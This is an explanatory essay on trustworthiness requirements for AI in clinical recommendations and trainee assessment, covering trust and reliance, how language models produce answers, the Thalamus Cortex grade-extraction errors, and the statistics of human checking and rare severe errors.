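# Trustworthiness requirements for AI in clinical recommendations and the assessment of trainees

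## What does it mean to call an AI output trustworthy?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now suggest diagnoses and treatments to clinicians, and they mark, summarise or screen the work of students and trainee professionals. Software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a particular patient is called clinical decision support. In both settings, somebody has to decide whether to act on each output, such as a treatment recommendation or a mark. Trustworthiness is the usual word for whatever would justify acting on it, but its meaning is not settled. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) brought together 18 experts from medicine, computer science, philosophy and other fields, and started by acknowledging that these disciplines share no definition of trust in AI.

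A hospital doctor is treating a man with pneumonia whose record shows a penicillin allergy and poor kidney function. She asks a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which antibiotic to give, and it returns a drug, a dose and a number of days. In another case, a medical student has written a page on how to investigate and treat a patient with chest pain, and a language model returns a mark out of 20 with a few lines of comment. The doctor can check the drug against the recorded allergy, and within days she will see whether the man improves, but an examiner has no comparable way to find out that a mark of 12 should have been 14.

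### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains that philosophy and psychology treat trust as an attitude one party holds towards another, and trustworthiness as a property of the other party. Reliance is an action. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) adopts a definition in which relying on a thing means acting on the supposition that it will behave in a certain way. People rely on microwave doors and tides in this sense, and a doctor who prescribes the drug an AI suggests relies on its output, whatever her attitude towards the software.

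How much people trust a source can differ considerably from how much they use it. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated human experts as more credible than AI but turned to AI more often, because it was easy to reach and nobody would judge them for asking. One student admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". An interview study cannot show how common this is, but it shows that a survey of users' trust may be a poor predictor of their behaviour.

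Clinicians can trust an AI tool, and rely on it, whether or not it deserves their trust. Suppose one hospital buys an antibiotic tool with polished explanations, and its doctors like it, although the software never reads the allergy field of the record. Another hospital has a tool that chose better than its junior doctors in careful testing, but the staff ignore it because an earlier version made a notorious mistake. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses the philosopher Onora O'Neill's terms for these two cases, misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust. A campaign to raise clinicians' trust in AI would help the second hospital but make the first more dangerous.

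### What carries over from trust between people

Clinical educators who write about trust mostly start from a management research paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party, and traces trustworthiness to three characteristics. Ability is skill within a specific domain; benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish profit motive; and integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. Each comes in degrees, and each can be missing while the others are present. For example, an expert and honest mentor who has no attachment to a junior colleague may reveal a mistake the colleague confided, for the good of the company. Predictability is not enough for trust, since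 employees stop bringing bad news to a boss who always punishes the person who brings it.

*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme, and a scale for deciding how far to entrust a tool with a task, to software used in training health professionals. Ability becomes accuracy at the task, integrity becomes transparency and honesty, and benevolence becomes alignment with ethical principles.

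Of the qualities that make a person trustworthy, ability applies most readily to software. For an antibiotic recommendation, it means choosing well for patients like this one, and success with bladder infections is little evidence of success with pneumonia. Ability is harder to define for marking, because it presupposes evidence that the mark reflects clinical reasoning and not, say, the length of the answer (assessment specialists call this validity). Integrity could mean that the sources and reasons on the screen match what actually produced the answer, or that the system holds the fortieth script to the same standard as the first. *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2024) singles out humility in trainees, meaning that they recognise their limits and ask for help. The equivalent for software is to flag a case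 outside its range instead of answering anyway.

Benevolence is difficult to apply to software, which does not wish anybody well, so "alignment with ethical principles" replaces it with something else. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that nothing can replace benevolence. A thief planning a burglary relies on a homeowner to leave her house at nine on Monday. A patient with a painful chronic illness relies on the GP who has supported him for 15 years. Both rely on someone, but only the patient trusts anyone. The philosophical accounts that Hatherley reviews attribute the difference to goodwill, or to an obligation that the trusted person takes on, and software has neither. If an AI system misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, it makes no sense to blame the system; people hold the designers, the clinician or the hospital responsible. Hatherley concludes that AI can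 be reliable but never trustworthy. Ryan agrees, and adds that talk of trustworthy AI draws responsibility away from those who build and use it.

There are several replies. Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, also opposes the vocabulary, but grants that some people do experience trust in AI, and that people trust animals and institutions, which are not human either. Simion and Kelp hold that an artefact's functions bring norms with them, and that an artefact disposed to meet those norms is trustworthy. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) doubts that a tool can have the kind of obligations this account requires. *Keep Trusting* defends the term by treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a shared core. Ferrario first asks whether reliance is appropriate, then treats trust as a measure of how efficient that reliance is, for instance how little monitoring it takes.

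Ferrario's order seems right for a doctor about to sign a prescription. The doctor needs to know whether relying on the tool is justified, and Hatherley and his critics can agree that reliance may be justified or unjustified. The objection is still useful because it rules out treating software as a well-meaning colleague. It also implies that questions about motive and blame should be directed at people, for example whose interests the maker had in mind when it tuned the product. A workable definition has to leave room for those people. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of a tool, and of the arrangements around it, that make reliance on its outputs justified.

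### The output, the system and the institution

Trustworthiness depends partly on the individual output. A system that has answered 97 of 100 cases correctly can still give the wrong recommendation for a man with pneumonia.

Some of an output's trustworthiness depends on the whole system that produced it, not only the model. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to two OpenAI models, three times each through the ChatGPT website and three times through the programming interface (API) that most researchers use for testing. GPT-5.3's answers were longer on the website (377 words on average, against 268 through the API) and easier to read, while GPT-5.4's were harder to read on the website. Clinical content differed less, but still measurably. A published test of a model is therefore not necessarily a test of the product a hospital has bought.

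Whether an output is trustworthy also depends on the institution using the software. Starke and colleagues describe software that reports on normal-looking chest X-rays automatically and passes the others to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 images from Finland, it flagged 99.8% of the abnormal ones but recognised only 36.4% of the normal ones as normal. It works as a cautious filter when radiologists check the flagged images, but in a clinic without radiologists it would raise false alarms for most healthy people. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (Goisauf and colleagues, 2025) describes breast-screening software trained mainly on images from elderly women with low-density breasts. It may do worse on young women with dense breasts, so doctors need a warning when such a patient comes up.

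Four parties share the work and the risk. The maker builds and sells the tool, often around a language model that another company trained. The deploying institution, such as a hospital or a medical school, chooses the tool, connects it to patient records or exam scripts, and sets the rules for its use. The overseer, here the prescribing doctor or the examiner, reviews outputs and can reject them. The patient or candidate is affected by the result, usually without having chosen the tool or seen how it works.

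A use is high-stakes when a wrong output can seriously and lastingly harm a person who cannot easily detect or undo it. The man with pneumonia may know about his penicillin allergy but not that co-amoxiclav contains a penicillin. A student who fails a final examination because of a model's mark can appeal, but has little basis for the appeal if nobody can give the reasons for the mark. Using the same model to mark a practice answer is low-stakes, because a wrong mark does little harm and the student can take the answer to a tutor.

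### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. Developers fit the function to enormous amounts of text and then adjust it further, partly with people's ratings of its answers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes newer "reasoning" models as generating and comparing several outcomes before settling on a final answer. These models, and the many products that also search the web or a set of documents, still produce their answers one token at a time.

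The software normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Suppose that when it reaches the drug's name, doxycycline has a probability of 60% and levofloxacin 30%. Levofloxacin will then appear in about three out of ten answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely token, and at zero it always picks that token.

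Even at a temperature of zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch, which varies with demand, can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) confirmed in a clinical task that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical outputs, and the three models it compared differed markedly in how repeatable their outputs were.

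How much inconsistency matters depends on what varies. When Pu and colleagues repeated a question to GPT-5.4 by the same route, on average only 17–18% of the web pages cited in either of two answers appeared in both. The diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts overlapped by roughly 62–66% across the two models. Doctors also vary, and in at least one comparison they varied more than models did. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), the median standard deviation of the models' ratings for one patient was 0.40 for long visits and 0.55 for short ones, against 0.77 and 1.39 for physicians. Such consistency is useful, particularly in marking, but it isn't enough to make a model trustworthy, because the model can recommend the same wrong drug every time.

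Good prose also does not help to tell a right answer from a wrong one, because the same process produces both equally smoothly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students facing a hard exam, because most tests of language models give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so tuning a model to score well favours a plausible guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human ratings can have the same effect, since raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A human writer who does not know the subject tends to stumble, so fluency is at least weak evidence of knowledge in a person, but not in a language model.

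Such fabrications, known as hallucinations, have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This decline helps the average patient but does not help doctors spot the hallucinations that remain. Rarer errors may also be harder to catch if reviewers develop automation bias, the habit of accepting automated outputs without adequate checking.

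### Harmful advice and missing advice

A model makes an error of commission when it recommends something harmful and an error of omission when it leaves out something needed. Suggesting amoxicillin, a penicillin, for the man with the allergy is an error of commission. Suggesting levofloxacin without mentioning that he needs a lower dose because of his kidneys is an error of omission. The terms also apply to marking, though a little less neatly. Passing an answer that would have killed the patient is an error of commission, and giving feedback that never mentions the student's dangerous drug dose is an error of omission.

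Omissions are probably harder to review than wrong recommendations. A doctor can look up a wrong drug named on the screen, but she can't check a missing warning unless she already knows it should be there. An overall accuracy figure can hide both this difference and the fact that the balance between kinds of error is partly a choice. Goisauf and colleagues discuss a related trade-off in cancer imaging. In breast screening, false alarms are acceptable to miss fewer cancers, because a biopsy can settle them, while software that tells small liver tumours from other lesions has to keep false alarms down.

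### Why a list of principles does not settle the matter

Public bodies have mostly defined trustworthy AI by listing principles. The best-known list, from the European Commission's expert group in 2019, has seven: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. *A Design Framework for operationalizing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) applies these to medicine and also covers guidance from the World Health Organization, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST and an international management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The FUTURE-AI initiative has six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The Council of Deans of Health's *Principles for the use of Generative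 AI in healthcare education* (2026) provides a set for healthcare education. The medical lists overlap heavily. Though their wording varies, they include fair treatment of different groups, openness about how the system works, dependable performance, and a way to trace what went wrong.

These are sensible things to ask of a supplier, but *A Design Framework* argues that most guidelines are too abstract for developers to know how to implement them, and Goisauf and colleagues warn that following principles cannot by itself guarantee ethical AI. More specific wording would help developers, but it would not help the doctor much, because the principles describe a system over its lifetime and she has to judge a single recommendation. A tool can be fair, well documented, robust in testing and fully auditable, and still wrongly suggest amoxicillin for this patient. To find out whether it has, she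 has to verify the output by checking it against other evidence: the allergy record, the kidney results and the local prescribing guideline. For the examiner, that evidence is the student's own page, read against the marking scheme.

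## Why are patient care and the assessment of trainees held to strict standards?

Checking every output takes doctors' and examiners' time, and nobody asks for it with software that recommends films. The usual case for strict standards in medicine and assessment is based on how severe the harm can be, who bears it, how late errors are discovered, how widely one model can repeat them, and what explanations people are owed. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and most also apply to human decisions.

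### Serious harm to people who cannot check

The severity of possible errors justifies strict standards for particular uses of AI more than for medicine as a whole, because the same tool could make both fatal and minor mistakes. Recommending amoxicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy can kill him within the hour, whereas recommending a course of antibiotics that is two days too long will usually do little harm. In assessment, a student who fails an exam can usually resit it after a delay of some months, but failing the last permitted attempt can end a medical career.

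Severity is also a reason not to wait too long. Pneumonia is dangerous without treatment, so a rule that holds back every answer until somebody is certain could harm patients by delaying their treatment.

A patient in an emergency department can't judge the hospital's software or switch to another, as a driver can with a bad satnav. An exam candidate has even less choice, because the exam is the only way into the profession. Market pressure does little to remove a bad tool, since the hospital or medical school buys it and other people suffer from its errors. Airline passengers can't judge or replace their aircraft either, but they can fly safely because engineers and inspectors check it for them. The patient's position is a good argument for having someone competent check the software, but it doesn't settle who that should be.

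### Errors that stay hidden and errors that repeat

A doctor treating pneumonia gets feedback within days. But if software misses a small lung tumour on a scan, the patient may find out two years later, when nobody thinks to connect the missed tumour with the software. Some errors in selection are never discovered, because a student whom a medical school wrongly fails never practises and so can't build up the record of safe work that would prove the school wrong. Without feedback, people can overrate a tool for years. Human examiners have the same problem, and in both cases institutions have to look for errors, for instance by having a second examiner mark a sample of scripts without seeing the first mark.

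A careless examiner affects perhaps a few hundred scripts, while a model can misread the same phrase in every script in the country. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, makes a similar point about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. A bias in one of these models can spread to every product built on it.

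If five training programmes each wrongly reject one good applicant in five, and they judge independently, the chance that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same software, and it makes the same mistake every time, the chance is one in five. The average error rate is the same, but with shared software the same applicants are rejected by every programme. Stanford University (2026) reported a study of AI hiring tools in which the algorithms were much more likely to act identically, and so to reject one person every time, than companies deciding independently would have been.

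Once somebody finds an error that an AI system repeats, a single correction can remove it everywhere, whereas an exam board would have to retrain its examiners one by one. But the correction comes too late for decisions that people have already made.

### Reasons that somebody can check

Patients need to know the reasons for a recommended treatment to decide whether to consent to it, and students who fail need to know why so that they can improve or appeal. Language models are weak at providing these reasons, because even experts struggle to explain how a model arrived at a particular mark. Williamson points out that people cannot give a complete and faithful account of the mental processes behind their decisions either, and that markers draw on an internalised sense of the standard as well as on written criteria.

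A doctor can justify lowering a dose by pointing to the patient's poor kidney results, and a colleague can check that justification against the record without knowing how the doctor reached the decision. A colleague can check a language model's justification in the same way, although a plausible explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. The duty to give reasons therefore does not by itself rule out AI, but it does require any mark out of 20 to be explained, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

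### Assessing people who will treat patients

The mark on a medical student's page about chest pain can affect both patients and the student. If the mark is too high, the school may qualify a doctor who cannot recognise a heart attack, and her patients will suffer. If it is too low, a capable student may lose years of work and sometimes a career. Raising the pass mark prevents some wrong passes but causes more wrong fails, so a school can't avoid both harms just by being stricter. Medical schools reduce the problem by assessing students many times over several years, which makes a single inaccurate mark less likely to decide the outcome.

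Researchers can test a treatment by its effect on patients, but there is no equivalent test for the marks given to trainees. Whether levofloxacin works for pneumonia does not depend on doctors' opinions of it. One patient's recovery proves little, since he might have recovered anyway, but researchers can compare death rates among hundreds of patients on different drugs.

Some questions take more judgement to mark than others. Williamson distinguishes three kinds of mark scheme. An objective scheme has one correct answer, as in a multiple-choice test, and a simple machine can apply it because experts decided the answer when they wrote the question. A points-based scheme lists things that earn credit, such as ordering an electrocardiogram for the patient with chest pain. In a levels-based scheme, the marker chooses the description of quality that best fits the answer, and the "true" mark is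 itself an expert judgement. Diagnosis can also depend on expert judgement. Psychiatrists, for example, often have no blood test or scan that could settle a disagreement.

If experts' judgement is what makes a mark correct, it matters whether people accept how the experts reached it. Williamson, drawing on work by Baird and colleagues and by Newton, describes qualifications as social contracts. Candidates take standardised tests on the promise that employers and universities will honour the results. Like a currency, a qualification holds its value only while people have confidence in it, so candidates need to know what examiners will assess and how. This reason for openness would remain even if a marking model were very accurate. One weakness of the argument is that the public can have great confidence in a system that marks badly.

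England broke this contract in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams and Ofqual calculated A-level grades with a statistical model. Teachers supplied a predicted grade for each student and a ranking within each subject. For larger classes, the model assigned grades mainly from the ranking and the school's past results. It lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. National results looked plausible, but an outstanding student at a school with a weak record could miss a grade because earlier students there had not achieved it. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual let students keep their teachers' grades where these were higher.

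### Wrong grades in Thalamus Cortex

A more recent case involved a tool that only had to copy grades, not award them. In the United States, medical graduates apply for residency, the years of supervised hospital work that lead to a specialty, through the Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS). The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) runs it. *Considerations for the equitable selection of thoracic surgery residents and fellows* reports that one route into chest surgery had more than 225 applicants for 54 places in 2025. Programmes have traditionally screened applicants partly by their grades in core clerkships, the main clinical placements of medical school. Those grades are hard to compare because schools use more than 40 grading scales, and some give "honors" to 5% of students while others give it to nearly everyone.

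The company Thalamus tried to solve this in Cortex, its software for screening applications. Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025) explains how it worked. The software turned each transcript into text, using a language model to read those that were only scanned images. An OpenAI model then picked out the grades in up to seven clerkships, and reviewers saw each grade beside a percentile and a graph of other applicants' grades from the same school. The percentile was the midpoint of the range occupied by students with that grade. If 80% of a class passed and 20% failed, a pass counted as the 60th percentile and a fail as the 10th, so misreading a pass as a fail would lower an applicant's percentile by 50 points.

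The AAMC made Cortex free to all ERAS programmes from July 2025. Programmes began reviewing applications on 24 September, and by early October users had reported that some of the grades displayed in Cortex were wrong. Thalamus, the company behind Cortex, first responded publicly in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025). It acknowledged "a small number of reports", stressed that the official transcripts had been correct and available throughout, and advised applicants not to contact programmes about the matter.

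Ten days later, Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) stated that the company had received 10 reports of inaccurate grades among more than 4,000 customer inquiries. The company said it had since run the affected transcripts through three OpenAI models, compared the results with a set of about 20,000 grades, and raised accuracy to more than 99.3%. The update gave no figure for accuracy before the fixes.

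If 0.7% of grades were wrong and the errors fell at random, nearly 5% of applicants with seven grades would have at least one wrong. The errors probably cluster in poor scans, so fewer applicants would be affected, but some would have several wrong grades. Thalamus had already warned that transcripts from international graduates were more likely to be faint, handwritten or scanned at an angle.

The 10 reports are poor evidence of how many errors there were, since they include only those that somebody noticed and reported. A reviewer who never opened the transcript would have had no error to report, which weakens the reassurance Thalamus drew from the cases it investigated, in all of which reviewers had found the right grade in the official documents.

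The company blamed errors in text recognition and denied that "AI hallucination" was the cause. That distinction is hard to maintain because, according to the company's own methodology document, a language model did the text recognition for scanned transcripts, and hallucination is one of the tool's risks. Whatever the cause, the effect is the same for an applicant wrongly shown as having a failing grade.

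In *GPT-5o-mini hallucinates medical residency applicant grades*, an anonymous applicant, medicalthrow, objected that the errors were often false failing grades and that Thalamus had kept the tool running. The post gives no count of the false failing grades. Others asked why Thalamus had not emailed every applicant. The company answered that it had wanted to avoid "unnecessary panic or confusion", and apologised to those who would have liked wider notice. Applicants were best placed to spot a wrong grade, since they knew their own, but they could not see what Cortex displayed.

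Thalamus expected reviewers to notice the software's mistakes, and it put a reminder in the product to check grades against the transcript. Yet the 2024 version of its methodology had listed analysis of grades "without manual review" of the transcript as a key feature. A reviewer who opens every transcript gains a percentile but saves little time, and reviewers were already short of time. *AI Transforms Otolaryngology* (Ahmed, Krane and colleagues, 2026) describes ear, nose and throat programmes struggling to read a rising number of applications thoroughly. In a press release about its plans for overseeing AI, Thalamus (2026) itself remarked that application volumes far exceed what human review can meaningfully handle, even though it relied on human reviewers to catch the software's mistakes.

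The harm may well have been small. Only about 10% of programmes had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants by mid-October, and the software did not let them filter or automatically reject applicants by the extracted grades. Thalamus saw no evidence that the errors had affected interviews. But applicants rarely learn why a programme turned them down, so such evidence would be hard to find.

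Thalamus afterwards labelled the extracted grades more clearly, let programmes hide them, and began comparing transcripts with the summary letters that medical schools send. By April 2026 it had convened advisory boards that included applicants, and was planning an inventory of its AI systems and records that outsiders could audit. It also promised a portal, due in July 2026, where applicants and schools could see and correct the extracted grades. AAMC's *Update from Leadership* announced a redesigned interface for applicants from 3 August and promoted it as faster and more intuitive, but this does not show that the portal opened. The portal is the most important of these changes because it would let people who know the correct grades, and have a strong reason to check them, find errors.

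### Are these the strictest standards?

Aviation is stricter about failure. US and European certification rules require that a fault capable of destroying an airliner be "extremely improbable", which official guidance defines as roughly one occurrence per billion flight hours. Neither medicine nor exam marking has a comparable limit on wrong diagnoses or marks.

Criminal courts are much stricter about some decisions than others. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), however, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending, even though its maker kept the formula secret. The court attached warnings and ruled that the score could not be decisive. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that COMPAS was right about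 65% of the time, no better than volunteers recruited online.

Standards in medicine and education are unusually strict about who makes a decision, but much looser about how often that person may be wrong. An airliner's autopilot may land the plane in fog while the pilots monitor it, but Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the sole marker of a student's work, however accurate it is. It is still an exaggeration to call the standards in medicine and education the strictest anywhere, although the EU's AI Act does class many AI tools in both fields as high-risk.

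### What strictness costs

The best argument against holding AI to strict standards is that people already make many serious errors. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimated that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year. Across the dangerous diseases they studied, doctors got the diagnosis wrong about 11% of the time on average, with rates from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62% for spinal abscesses. The national total is extrapolated from several sources and could be far from the true number. In *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care*, Auerbach, Lee and colleagues (2024) counted errors directly. They reviewed the records of 2,428 such patients at 29 US hospitals and found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23%. These were among the sickest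 patients, so the rate on an ordinary ward is presumably lower.

Exam marking is also inconsistent in some subjects. *Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 report for Ofqual by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, estimates how often candidates in England receive the grade that senior examiners' marks would have given them. The probability was 96% for one mathematics qualification but only 52% for one in English language and literature. Most of the mismatches are probably by a single grade, and the senior examiners' marks are themselves judgements.

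With baselines like these, keeping a better tool out of use does harm. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 11 in 100 patients with some disease, and would misdiagnose 8 in 100 with the tool's help. If there are 10,000 such patients a year, each year of delay means 300 extra misdiagnoses. Nobody will trace those patients or write about them, whereas a single death after bad advice from an AI may make the news. A regulator who thinks only about harm from bad AI advice will be too cautious.

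A tool can also increase errors. If it distracts doctors and they misdiagnose 13 in 100, adopting it adds 200 misdiagnoses a year, and its maker's brochure may look the same as it would for a tool that helps. Only evidence from the setting where people will use the tool can show whether it reduces errors or adds them. The human error rate is therefore a good reason to run the tests quickly, but it doesn't justify skipping them. The tests should compare the tool with the doctors and examiners who do the work, including their mistakes. Better average accuracy would still leave some of the earlier concerns in place, because it doesn't help an applicant whom the same software misjudges at every programme.

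## How reliable must an output be before people act on it?

How reliable an output must be before people act on it depends on the task and the person checking it, as well as on the tool. Suppose a manufacturer reports that its antibiotic tool is right 97% of the time. A doctor can't decide from that figure alone whether to act on the next recommendation, because it doesn't reflect how much harm a wrong answer would do or how likely she is to notice one. It also averages easy and hard cases together. An examiner using a marking tool has the same problem.

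### When a check is worth making

Checking an output might seem harmless at worst. But checks take time, and the overseer will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Whether a check does more good than harm depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the output is wrong
- d, the chance that the overseer catches and corrects a wrong output
- L, the loss from a wrong output that nobody catches
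- c, the cost of the check
- f, the chance that the overseer overturns a correct output
- M, the loss when that happens

If nobody checks, the average loss per output is p·L. If the overseer checks everything, the losses are the cost of the check (c), the errors she misses (p·(1 − d)·L) and the correct outputs she spoils ((1 − p)·f·M). Checking pays when these add up to less than p·L, which simplifies to:

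p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

The left side is the harm that checking prevents, and the right side is the expense and harm that it adds.

Suppose the tool is wrong 3% of the time (p = 0.03), the doctor catches 65% of its errors (d = 0.65), both kinds of mistake do equal harm (L = M), and the check takes almost no time or money. The left side is then 0.0195·L. If she overturns 1% of correct outputs, the right side is 0.0097·L and checking helps. If she overturns 10%, the right side is 0.097·L and checking does about five times as much harm as good. Checking breaks even when she overturns about 2% of correct outputs.

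| For every 1,000 outputs | No check | Check, f = 0.01 | Check, f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors that get through | 30 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 0 | 9.7 | 97 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 30 | 20.2 | 107.5 |

These numbers are illustrative, but the pessimistic case is plausible. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer exam-style questions alone, then showed them a language model's answers. Doctors who had been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong. The study's counts also imply that doctors finished with a wrong answer in about 10% of the cases where the model was right.

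The two losses are rarely equal. Missing a penicillin allergy can be fatal, while replacing a suitable antibiotic with a slightly less suitable one usually does little harm. If the first loss (L) is 50 times the second (M), checking is worthwhile even if the doctor overturns 10% of correct outputs, because it prevents about ten times as much harm as it adds.

Some outputs also take much more work to check than others. *The Checking Problem*, a 2026 paper on regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using even if people review everything, provided that checking an output takes much less work than producing it, as when software copies figures out of a document. The tool is not worth using when checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. A doctor can compare a drug with the allergy record in seconds, but an examiner who wants to check a mark out of 20 has to read the page and, in effect,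 mark it again.

### When the tool is better than its overseer

As tools improve, the error rate p falls and checking prevents less harm, but the harm from overturning correct outputs hardly changes. If the error rate is 1% instead of 3% and the other numbers stay the same, checking does more good than harm only if the doctor overturns fewer than about 0.7% of correct outputs. She may also catch a smaller share of the errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so verification can take more resources when output becomes very accurate. Overconfidence in the tool can also let more errors through. In the reviewing model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reviewer who overrates whoever drafted the work checks less and misses more errors.

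Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. They rely partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Pairing people with AI improved results where people alone had done better than AI, and worsened them where AI alone had done better. Two of the four authors have financial interests in medical AI, and most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. But the doctors whom Chanda and colleagues studied fit the pattern. The model's help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the model's own answers were right about 87% of the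 time, by the study's counts.

The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and doubts that anybody with chest pain wants a language model to treat them. He may well be right about what patients want, but that doesn't show that the doctor's check makes them safer.

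The value of a doctor's check depends on how she makes it. If she works out the treatment from scratch and overrules the tool whenever they differ, she will overturn correct outputs about as often as she makes mistakes herself. If the tool is the better prescriber, most of the disagreements will be her errors. But if she overrules it only when she finds a fact that conflicts with the recommendation, such as an allergy in the record, she will rarely overturn a correct one. This narrower check can be worthwhile even when the tool is much better than she is at choosing antibiotics. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), good oversight should reduce the risks that human intervention introduces, as well as the risks from the AI.

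### Showing that severe errors are rare

The checking rule needs a value for p, which is hard to establish for severe errors because a test may not contain any. If a maker tries its tool on 200 patients and sees no dangerous recommendations, the true rate could still be 1.5%.

If the true rate of severe errors is r, the chance that n independent cases contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound, r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because any higher rate would produce n cases without a severe error less than 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for early trials of treatments. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is very close to 3/n once n is above 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues,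 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications for their operations.

To show that a tool makes severe errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, a hospital needs about 3,000 cases without one. A single severe error raises the requirement to about 4,700. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), showing a rate below 1 in 100 takes only 299 error-free trials, which many existing test sets could provide.

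The reviewers also have to recognise severe errors. If they catch only 65% of them, finding none in 3,000 cases supports an upper bound on the severe error rate of about 1 in 650, not 1 in 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and they often aren't. Running 300 patients through a model ten times each produces 3,000 outputs, but the model may make the same mistake all ten times. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each medical exam question in a set. All eight agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of those. The models were small, so a leading model would probably do better, but repeating a question would still be a poor substitute for asking a new one. Different patients can also be too alike. Testing a model on 3,000 patients from a hospital that always records allergies in the same field provides little evidence of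 how it would perform at a hospital where doctors type them into free-text notes.

A clean record is also evidence only about the version of the system that produced it. A hospital that uses a tool 50 times a day needs 60 days to collect 3,000 cases. If the maker replaces the underlying model every two months, the hospital will have to start again just as it finishes its count, unless it has good reason to think the new version behaves like the old one. Better average scores are not enough, because a new model can make fewer mistakes overall and still make a dangerous one that the old model didn't.

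### Performance for each group

The rule of three also applies within groups of patients, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 60 of the 3,000 patients have poor kidney function and no severe errors are seen among them, then by this rule their rate of severe errors could still be as high as 5%.

Relying on average accuracy can also lead a hospital to the wrong decision about whether doctors should check a tool's recommendations. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 patients have healthy kidneys and 50 have poor kidneys, and that the tool is wrong for 2% of the first group and 30% of the second. It makes 34 errors, so its overall accuracy is 96.6%. Suppose also that doctors catch 65% of errors but overturn 10% of correct outputs, and that the two kinds of mistake do equal harm. Based on the average accuracy, doctors shouldn't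 check at all. For the patients with poor kidneys, however, checking prevents nearly three times as much harm as it causes. The hospital should have doctors check the recommendations for those patients, but it can discover this only by measuring the groups separately.

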